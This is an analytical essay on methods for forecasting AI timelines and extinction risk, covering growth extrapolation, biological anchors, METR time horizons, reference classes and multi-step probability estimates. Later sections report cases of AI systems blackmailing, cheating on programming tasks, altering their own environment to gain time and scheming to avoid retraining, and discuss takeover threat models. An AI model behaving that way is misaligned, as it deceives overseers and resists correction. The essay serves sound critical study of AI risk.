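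Hanson checked his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The simpler one gave a 35-fold increase in world product, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred one gave 22-fold, mostly because it put the shift to industry forty years too late. This is a fair test of forecasting growth within a mode that has already begun, but the forecast about AI concerns a mode that hasn't. A closer test is to imagine someone applying the method in 1700. From the two earlier speed-ups, of 152 and 246 times, they would have predicted that a farming economy doubling every 909 years would give way to one doubling every four to six years. That is too fast, but much closer to what happened than a forecast that the economy would keep doubling every 909 years. However, nobody in 1700 had Hanson's list of modes, which he drew up knowing what happened later.

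Data for the early part of the record are also very sparse. Hanson's figures for the first million years or so of hunting come from two population estimates, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". A commenter on the EA Forum discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that anyone proposing a growth model has to state how large and how regular its errors should be, because otherwise any curve can be said to fit.

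Open Philanthropy has published a rival reading of the same history, in which growth speeds up gradually as the economy gets bigger, so there are no separate modes and no ratios to extrapolate. On Hanson's reading, the economy could go from ordinary growth to doubling every year within about three years. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a smoother acceleration, predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The slowdown since 1975 fits neither reading well, and AI Impacts thought it unclear whether a forecaster should extend the long acceleration or the recent stagnation.

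### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast was probably too conservative, because it didn't account for what would cause the next speed-up.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorts problems by how well people understand their causes. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part of the problem precisely. He calls this the "strong inside view". He recommends the outside view when a new case closely resembles many past ones and planners tend to be too optimistic. When something is new and its causes have changed, he thinks neither works. Forecasters are then left with the "weak inside view", in which they consider the causes and draw only loose conclusions where the evidence is heavily on one side. They may say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time will halve.

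Yudkowsky would still trust these vague conclusions over a precise extrapolation if they rest on deeper causes. It made no sense to him to forecast, as Hanson did, that the economy would double every month whatever the next big invention was. He could believe in a doubling time of seven years if the invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, but he would expect something far more drastic from an AI that redesigned itself and thought at the speed of transistors.

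Hanson replied that he had never claimed this. His estimate was an average over everything the next big innovation might be, and he agreed that different innovations could have different effects. He also gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. So the two disagreed less about growth than it seemed, but they differed on how power would be distributed. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

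Hanson then tested the causal theory against the past. Yudkowsky had argued that history speeds up most when the process that produces designs itself changes, as when human culture joined natural selection, and less with improvements such as writing and science. Hanson replied that, if so, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, but the growth data show three speed-ups of similar size. He added that writing appeared at about the same time as farming but can't plausibly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. The early data are too poor for this test to refute the theory, but it shows that a causal theory about the future usually has implications about the past that critics can check.

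Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which a surface trend and a weak inside view had clashed. The slowdown in processor speeds that Muehlhauser later described is close to such a case, since it was easier to foresee from its causes than from the trend. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, the first molecule that copied itself, gives him only limited support. He says no extrapolation from the lifeless universe could have predicted life, but admits that he wouldn't have predicted it from the causes either.

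### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contrasts the outside view with a better-known version of his own argument, the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the bank stopped restraining inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model what stays fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

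Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the law at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because chips improve when engineers work out how to improve them, so faster engineers should produce faster improvement. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If its next generation of chips still took eighteen months, it would have spent a million and a half years of thought on them.

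The disagreement depends on how much more thought each generation of chips needs than the last. Suppose AI systems take over chip design, the first generation takes them eighteen months, and each generation doubles their speed. The extra thought each generation needs then determines how long the later ones take.

| Thought needed for each generation | Months taken by the first four generations |
|---|---|
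| The same as the last | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 |
| Twice the last | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| Three times the last | 18, 27, 41, 61 |

In the first row, the times never add up to more than 36 months, however many generations there are, so in theory computing speed becomes infinite after three years. Yudkowsky gives this sum but doesn't take it literally, since physical limits would intervene. The second row is Moore's law as Kurzweil drew it, and in his impromptu reply Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of designing chips might rise in step with the machines' ability. Yudkowsky thought it would take a miracle for chips to become so much harder to design just as AI started designing them.

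Chip engineers have had more help over time. Yudkowsky notes that designing a modern processor already requires computers, and he suspects that in many fields exponentially more investment has bought roughly constant yearly progress. If engineers' tools and numbers grew with every generation of chips while the pace stayed the same, the work must have been getting harder all along. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten the time that factories and experiments take. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can directly observe how the difficulty grows and that complicated models are hard to fit to little data.

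The Lucas critique still applies to the old curve. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the point where machines do the research is assuming the second row, knowingly or not. But the critique doesn't establish which row is true, and it gives no dates. Yudkowsky himself listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things people probably can't know.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined trends with a causal model. She tried to estimate when someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain as a guide to how much computation would be enough, so people call the method *biological anchors*.

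1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. A common central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Use this to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with the methods of 2020. A low estimate is everything one brain computes while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so that comes to 10²⁴ operations. A very high estimate, about 10⁴¹, is everything that the nervous systems of all our ancestors computed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.
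3. Project how fast computing will get cheaper, how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, and how much the largest developers will spend.
4. Find the year in which each amount becomes affordable, and average the results according to how plausible each anchor seems.

Cotra's median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation.

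Kokotajlo found people calling this model both an outside view and an inside view, and each label fits part of it. Like an outside view, it extends measured trends in its third step and uses anchors that compare AI with things that already exist, though a single brain and a single history of evolution don't make a reference class. Like an inside view, it depends on a causal claim, that the main obstacle to transformative AI is getting enough computation. To someone who starts from the record of past technologies, the model looks detailed but full of guesses, whereas Yudkowsky criticized it as a surface trend combined with a poor analogy.

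He had held that opinion for a long time. In *The Weak Inside View* he recalls that he once extrapolated the arrival of "human-equivalent hardware" himself, following Hans Moravec, but stopped when he realised that the numbers would mean nothing unless programmers copied the brain's own algorithms. His 2021 essay against Cotra's report makes the same case at length. He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't constrain how much the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody thinks that AI became possible once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed out that Moravec had used his method in 1988 to forecast human-level AI by about 2010.

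Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking the report as if it claimed to pinpoint a year. He thought it more useful as a loose upper limit, because if a developer can afford to repeat something like the whole of evolution, it would be surprising if nobody had found a cheaper way by then. This argument supports a claim about the century reasonably well, but it gives weaker support for 2050 in particular. Yudkowsky's objection also doesn't show whether the report's estimate is too high or too low, because a design unlike the brain might need far less computation or far more.

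Scott Alexander parodied the method before partly accepting it. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon, which the scientist thinks is about 220 miles wide. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, so with a doubling every eighteen years, ships would reach that size in about 2050. Still, Alexander thought that natural and artificial versions of the same thing often have roughly similar efficiencies, and that computation has driven AI progress fairly reliably. Given these two assumptions, he wrote of Cotra's report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

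The argument started again in December 2025, when Yudkowsky asked readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed. One commenter called biological anchors "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches". The commenter agreed that Cotra's original dates were too late, mainly because the model left out how AI would help AI research, but said that the same style of reasoning had more or less worked when people tried it on a few technologies with known histories.

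The commenter conceded that this evidence was fragile. It came from an eight-page document, and the person applying the method has to choose what to compare. They could, for instance, compare an artificial network with a brain by the amount of training each receives instead of by size. Before fully believing the evidence, the commenter wanted clear rules for choosing the measure, more examples, and a check on whether the gap between natural and artificial versions would have looked the same in 1950 or 2000.

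Another participant asked whether an argument that is a bit crazy should move anyone just because it is the best on offer. People can produce crazy arguments for AGI in any year, the participant said, so one for 2050 is hardly evidence that AGI will arrive then. The commenter agreed about how to treat a bad argument but thought this one was less bad. The framework had a moderate chance of being a good way to think about the subject, and someone who starts with almost no idea can learn a lot even from a rough argument.

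If computation keeps growing about fivefold a year, in line with the figures from Sarma and colleagues, a forecaster who misjudges the amount required by a factor of ten will get the date wrong by less than a year and a half, and one who misjudges it by a factor of a thousand will be wrong by a little over four years. An anchor can therefore be very inaccurate and still give a usable date, provided that the growth continues and that computation is what researchers lack. Yudkowsky disputes the second condition, which data on chip prices cannot settle.

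### METR's time horizons

The most quoted trend of recent years measures what AI systems can do, rather than what goes into them, as Cotra's model does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method, which uses 228 software tasks. The length of each task is the time a professional software engineer needs to complete it. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes.

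A horizon of eight hours means that a model completes about half of the test tasks that would take a professional eight hours, however quickly the model does them. The name misleads people into thinking that the model can work alone for eight hours, or that it can do a whole day of anyone's job.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the starting date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figures of a doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 release, *Time Horizon 1.1*, adds a doubling every 89 days since 2024. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person a working week, month or year. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from an eight-hour working day to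 each of these lengths at each of the three rates.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | To a week (40 hours) | To a month (167 hours) | To a year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

The statistical uncertainty in each rate is smaller than this. The 95 percent range is 162 to 223 days for the full period and 107 to 161 days since 2023, so the two ranges do not quite overlap. A forecaster who reports only one of them leaves out the larger uncertainty, which is whether the recent speed-up will last. People chose the later starting points after noticing the speed-up, so that choice is open to the same bias as the choice of a reference class.

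The obvious way to settle it would be to look at the newest models, but METR said in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves such models out of its fits for this reason. The trouble is that the suite has few tasks long enough to make these models fail. Suppose the longest ten tasks take eight hours each, and a model solves seven of them. The 50 percent point then lies beyond the tasks themselves, and the analyst has to find it by continuing the fitted curve. With a plausible slope, seven successes out of ten give a horizon of about 21 hours, and eight out of ten give about 40. One extra success nearly doubles the result. (These numbers are invented, but the problem is the same for any test that most models pass.)

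The trend also depends on the kind of task. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Those horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they raise the possibility that some of METR's faster growth came from models making better use of written reasoning, a gain developers might not be able to repeat.

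So anyone who picks a starting year needs a reason from outside the series to think the process changed then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the rate since 2023 because it better covers the time in which people have applied frontier AI systems to research. Someone else might prefer the longer series on the grounds that spending on computation can't keep growing at its recent pace.

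The same paper splits the growth by cause, which is more informative than either line. Drawing on earlier work, it attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computation. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. The paper's range for the algorithms' share, 31 to 71 percent, gives a doubling time of 185 to 423 days. Even these estimates assume researchers could keep improving algorithms without more computers for their experiments, which is doubtful.

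Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving algorithms. A model that could reliably do a year of a software engineer's work would presumably be doing a lot of AI research by then. Yudkowsky's question to Kurzweil therefore applies to the right-hand column of the table. Human researchers produced the trend, and the column extends it into a period when they may no longer be doing most of the research.

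## Estimating the danger from AI by comparison

A forecaster who knew when AI would surpass people would still not know how dangerous it would be. To estimate the danger from past cases, the forecaster needs a class of cases in which something similar might have destroyed or permanently overpowered those it affected. People have proposed several such classes, and the resulting estimates of the chance of human extinction range from almost zero to near certainty.

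### From failed prophecies to vanished species

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, put numbers on many of these comparisons. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. The class in the last row of the table comes from Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023).

| Reference class | What happened to past members | Chance of extinction it suggests |
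|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | All failed | Close to zero |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | Humanity survived them all | 0.6 to 6 percent |
| Recognised dangers, such as nuclear war and asteroids | No human extinction | About 0.005 percent over fifty years |
| Species that met a more capable one | Most survived, but many large animals died out after humans arrived | 0.1 to 50 percent |
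| Human ancestors that had more intelligent successors | None is left | Close to 100 percent |

Alexander offered his reference class only to show how easily someone can answer one comparison with another. It is a weak forecast because some of these ancestors disappeared by evolving into their successors, and none designed its successor.

Freitas-Groff estimated the danger from inventions with a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary case of each outcome to the record instead of a whole one. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 1/(2*n* + 2). His lowest estimate, 0.6 percent, corresponds to about 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3 percent, to about 7. Laplace's rule would roughly double both. Because the record contains no extinctions, the estimate depends on how many inventions the forecaster thinks were threatening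 and on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these figures as upper limits, since they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

Nuclear weapons seem a closer match for AI than inventions in general, because their makers knew how destructive they were. One estimate Freitas-Groff cites gives nuclear war a one in two million chance each year of ending human life or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or 0.0025 percent over fifty years. Figures like this come from models because there is no set of past human extinctions to count. Freitas-Groff thinks they are probably too low for AI, because an AI with its own goals could hunt down survivors, unlike an asteroid. He adds that they might be too high, because scientists have much better evidence that an asteroid could kill everyone than that AI could. The decades without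 nuclear war also reflect the effect of treaties, hotlines and fear, so they are little help in judging the danger of a technology that doesn't have those precautions yet.

### Why nobody records their own extinction

Taw's class of failed prophecies is biased in a way that adding more cases can't fix. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction on record must have failed. The perfect safety record of past inventions is biased in the same way, because nobody would be left to record an invention that had killed everyone.

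Suppose a hundred inhabited planets each develop seven inventions that look dangerous. On fifty of the planets, each invention has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. On the other fifty, the inventions are harmless. After all seven inventions, people are still alive on about 24 of the dangerous planets, and their history books look exactly like those on the safe planets.

Of the planets that still have living inhabitants, 24 out of 74 are dangerous. A survivor who reasons from this count will put the chance that their own planet is dangerous at about 32 percent, and will conclude that survival is some evidence of safety. Another survivor may reason that they could only ever have observed their own survival, and keep their estimate at 50 percent. Philosophers still argue about which of them is right. On either view, the danger can be substantial even if no disaster has happened so far.

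Freitas-Groff thinks this problem mainly affects estimates of natural risks, which humans had to survive for a very long time before anyone could study them. It matters less for nuclear and biological weapons because they are recent. It also largely doesn't affect the record of other species, because humans survived to study the ones that went extinct.

### Gorillas, mammoths and mice

Arguments about AI risk often compare people's future with the situation of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff put a number on this comparison by using the extinction rate of megafauna, very large animals such as mammoths. About half of megafauna species died out shortly after humans arrived, though scientists disagree about how much of this a changing climate caused. If an advanced AI would be to people what people were to mammoths, that rate suggests a 50 percent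 chance of human extinction.

But other intelligent animals have not done the same. Dividing the 50 percent among the eight living species of great ape gives an average of 6 percent per species, and dividing it among some 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

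Choosing between these figures requires a view about what made humans so destructive, which counting species can't provide. If it was a general ability to plan, cooperate and build on earlier knowledge, an AI with more of that ability belongs in the same class as humans, and the harmlessness of chimpanzees is irrelevant. If it was some rarer combination of traits and circumstances, superior intelligence alone is much weaker evidence of danger.

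### Two ways of averaging

Freitas-Groff reported two averages for each class. For the chance of extinction within fifty years, the species figures have an ordinary weighted mean of 6.7 percent and a geometric mean of 0.5 percent. He calculated the geometric mean from odds, which in effect averages orders of magnitude. For example, 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.11 percent is odds of about 1 to 900. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 25 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 30, or about 3 percent.

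His summary also contains two estimates that are much further apart, 6.0 percent and 0.014 percent, where the choice of average appears to change the answer by a factor of 425. Both estimate the share of other species' resources that a newly capable species takes over within fifty years, not the chance of extinction. Freitas-Groff started with nine measures of human dominance, including the share of land that people use (50 percent), the share of living matter made up of people and domesticated species (0.016 percent) and the average decline of wildlife populations since 1970 (69 percent). He then added versions divided among the great apes and the primates. Finally, he halved the averages to give equal weight to an AI that repeats the whole of human expansion within fifty years and one that moves as slowly as a biological species and achieves almost nothing in that time.

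Most of the factor of 425 seems to come from a mistake. Freitas-Groff's description calls for dividing each measure separately by 8, 450, 4 and 72, the numbers of great ape species, primate species, great ape genera and primate genera. But the smallest value in his summary matches, to three digits, the smallest measure divided by all four numbers in succession and then halved, which amounts to dividing it by about two million. With separate divisions and equal weights, the two averages are about 7 and 0.6 percent, a factor of about eleven. The averaging rule still changes the result roughly tenfold, for resources as well as for extinction.

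The geometric mean makes sense when several people estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, because it stops one wild overestimate from dominating. But Freitas-Groff's figures differ because they rest on different ideas of what AI resembles. If there is an even chance that AI would be as destructive as humans were and an even chance that it would be like an average primate, the probability of extinction is the arithmetic mean of the two figures, about 25 percent.

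In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6 percent, but argued that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. This could be true, but people deciding on precautions don't know which world they live in. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the risk is probably 0.1 percent, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 3.1 percent.

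Across all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates of the share of resources that AI would control were much higher, at 5 to 60 percent, partly because he also compared AI with governments and corporations, which already control a great deal. He acknowledged that such control could even be good for people. He offered the figures as a starting point for discussion and thought readers should adjust them for other arguments.

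### The case against any reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on numbers like these at all. Car insurers can estimate the risk of an accident from past drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. Political events, such as Greece leaving the euro, are harder to classify. They accept that these differences are a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is far less like any past event than even the strangest political upheaval is. They say that extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

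A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, and can work out how much rarer large ones are and roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might escape control. Forecasters therefore rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that even careful forecasters in the same tournament disagreed by a factor of a hundred or more.

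Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores reliably show who is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

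This is too pessimistic. If both forecasters answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 questions would be enough. Far fewer would be needed if they were all about rare events. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, which would be some evidence of exaggeration. A tournament with enough questions about rare events could therefore expose the habit, but it would still be unclear whether someone who exaggerated the risk of bridge collapses also exaggerated the risk of extinction.

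Narayanan and Kapoor think that a democratic government that wants to impose burdens on people, for example by restricting AI models that anyone can download, owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They don't claim to have shown that the risk is low, and they don't object to researchers or companies using such forecasts. They recommend that governments adopt policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. This test is demanding. By the same standard, no town would build a flood barrier, because a barrier is useless unless there is a flood.

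In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the two compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect AI to spread gradually too, giving society time to notice problems and fix them. The comparison may be a good guide to how fast businesses adopt AI. But anyone who concludes from it that extinction is unlikely is assuming that AI resembles electricity in the ways that affect whether people lose control of it. The two writers' own 2024 essay gives reasons to doubt such inferences.

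### Uncertainty is not safety

A missing base rate doesn't make an event improbable. Alexander calls it the *safe uncertainty fallacy* to argue that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels. Cowen called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

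Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. There is no base rate for what such ships do, but few people would find this reassuring. It wouldn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to converting us to their religion, and give each a 1 percent chance, because thinking of a hundred more would halve the estimated danger. It would be just as wrong to treat the risk as zero until someone proved otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, dismissed person-to-person spread because nobody had studied it.

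The starship comparison only works against people who accept that something more capable than humans is coming. Someone who doubts that AI will get that far can reject the comparison, but that disagreement is about AI's abilities, and appealing to uncertainty doesn't settle it either.

Alexander's alternative is less convincing. He writes that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. But a person could be equally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, bring lasting prosperity or change very little, and these three outcomes can't each have a 50 percent chance. Alexander doesn't follow the rule here either. He put the chance of extinction at 33 percent, an estimate he says came from thinking about the question at length.

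He also barely answers Cowen's best point, which is that people who keep thinking about the future tend to become gloomier because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it would hold together. This is a sensible reason to discount a vivid story of disaster, just as planners should discount a vivid story of success. It doesn't show how large the discount or the resulting estimate should be.

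### Can the argument be tested?

People who think AI is very dangerous mostly argue from mechanisms. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine its goals, because many goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They expect that a far more capable AI would act on whatever goals it had ended up with, and would kill everyone as a side effect. Developers would have only one try, because they would have to get the AI's goals right before it became too powerful to correct.

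In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book offers parables where it needs evidence. The three have a stake in the question because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They want a falsifiable prediction from the theory about present systems, not proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. The book's online supplement lists alarming behaviour by AI systems, such as blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of these things.

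They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any friendly behaviour as something the AI learned to display. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which nobody takes seriously without specific evidence.

Their case depends on comparisons too. We know from long experience of colleagues that most people who bring cookies are harmless, but we have no such record for AI systems much more capable than people. They argue that developers will get more than one try, as engineers did when they made cars and planes safer through repeated testing. They add that power comes in degrees. Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world, and they expect AI to spend time at such intermediate levels while people correct its faults. This is a fair objection to drawing a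 sharp line between AI that can't take over and AI that can. It is less reassuring if AI passes through those levels quickly, or if it behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to need to.

By 2026, sceptics were making a broader version of the complaint. They argue that when someone mentions that people have controlled dangerous groups before, or that new technologies run into practical bottlenecks, believers answer that AI is different. Believers say that superintelligence is unlike any past case and that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, believers can claim it differs from each comparison in whatever way suits their argument, so no present evidence can count against them. These sceptics add that historians still disagree about what caused major events with full archives, so an armchair prediction about something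 unprecedented should be even less reliable.

That last point counts equally against a confident prediction that all will be well. The rest of the complaint is strongest against a believer who says only that AI is different. A believer who names the relevant difference and explains why it matters has made a claim that others can examine. For instance, television and the telephone never threatened to do most intellectual work, and we can see why AI might without using a base rate. In the EA Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader defended this kind of reasoning by saying that some of the relevant behaviour can't appear until AI is capable enough to produce it. Another thought the dispute over alien motives missed the point, since a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster.

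A theory about mechanisms can also yield predictions about weaker systems. Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), expects AI systems to gather resources and avoid being shut down in small ways long before any of them considers taking over the world. He cites an automated research system from the company Sakana that altered its own environment to get more time for its work, and a version of Anthropic's model Claude that schemed to avoid being retrained. A critic disputed the Claude evidence in the discussion below the essay, arguing that Claude had generalised reasonably from its training and that later versions hadn't done the same.

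The next stage will be harder to test. Harms expects an AI's first serious thoughts of gaining power to sound benevolent, perhaps like a wish to reach more people to help them, but a harmless AI might write the same thing. Believers could answer the charge of unfalsifiability more fully by saying in advance how capable a system must be before the danger appears, and what they expect to see, or not see, just below that point.

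### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith used six steps.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms them at important tasks | 65% |
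| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Moderate changes to the inputs can move the result that far. Raising the two 40 percent figures to 60 percent, for example, gives 12 percent.

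The method helps readers see where they disagree, but it can also make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky called this the *multiple stage fallacy*. His example was a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 percent chance of winning. Trump won. A candidate who survived the first three stages would have shown that he was much stronger than Silver assumed, so his chances at the later stages should have been well above 50 percent.

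Harms quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people make three errors when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. They don't revise their later estimates enough after assuming that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose moderate probabilities, so adding more stages pushes the product towards zero.

### Five chances to avoid disaster

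Harms was replying to a philosophy blogger's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways that humanity might avoid catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed.

| Way out | Chance it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent AI that acts on its own goals | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
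| Further research makes it safe | 70% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

A catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist, but he calls a risk of this size insane. He denies committing the multiple stage fallacy, saying he estimated each chance on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake, finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting to multiply the chances of its steps.

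Harms, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the blogger's reasons don't match those assumptions. The blogger is optimistic about further research partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But at that stage he is supposed to be assuming that such training has already failed. He also lists the same methods for noticing bad behaviour under more than one heading. Counting them as separate safeguards would make the product too low.

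A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose controlling AI is either easy or hard, with a two-in-three chance that it is easy, and nobody knows which. The table covers the middle three safeguards.

| | If control is easy | If control is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training fails | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Further research fails | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Nobody shuts the AI down in time | 20% | 80% | 40% |
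| All three fail | 0.2% | 39.2% | 13.2% |

The averages for the three safeguards are the same as in the blogger's calculation. Multiplying them gives 3.6 percent, but the true chance that all three fail is 13.2 percent, because when one fails, control is probably hard and the others will probably fail too. After including the first and last ways out, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent instead of 2.6 percent. Someone who had updated on each failure would have thought, after ordinary training failed, that further research had about a 43 percent chance of working, not 70 percent.

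The link between stages can also lower the risk. If a visible failure of ordinary training frightened companies into taking safety seriously, further research might be more likely to succeed. Raising its chance of success from 70 to 85 percent and leaving the blogger's other figures alone reduces the estimate to 1.3 percent. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one describes a world in which the earlier safeguards have already failed, but such worlds are hard to imagine.

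Harms also thinks the five stages leave out several kinds of disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to build a weapon, or humanity gradually losing its influence as AI outcompetes it. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8 percent chance, so his 2.6 percent estimate doesn't cover the total danger from AI and isn't comparable with estimates that do.

The blogger defends his calculation by saying that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms objects that dividing the future into stages is already a kind of inside view, and that a person imagining such specific circumstances has no outside view to fall back on. He shows that dividing the future this way can also exaggerate danger. If someone gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for a distant year like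 2093, they will get a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. At 99.99 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent, and nobody has a record from which to choose between the two figures.

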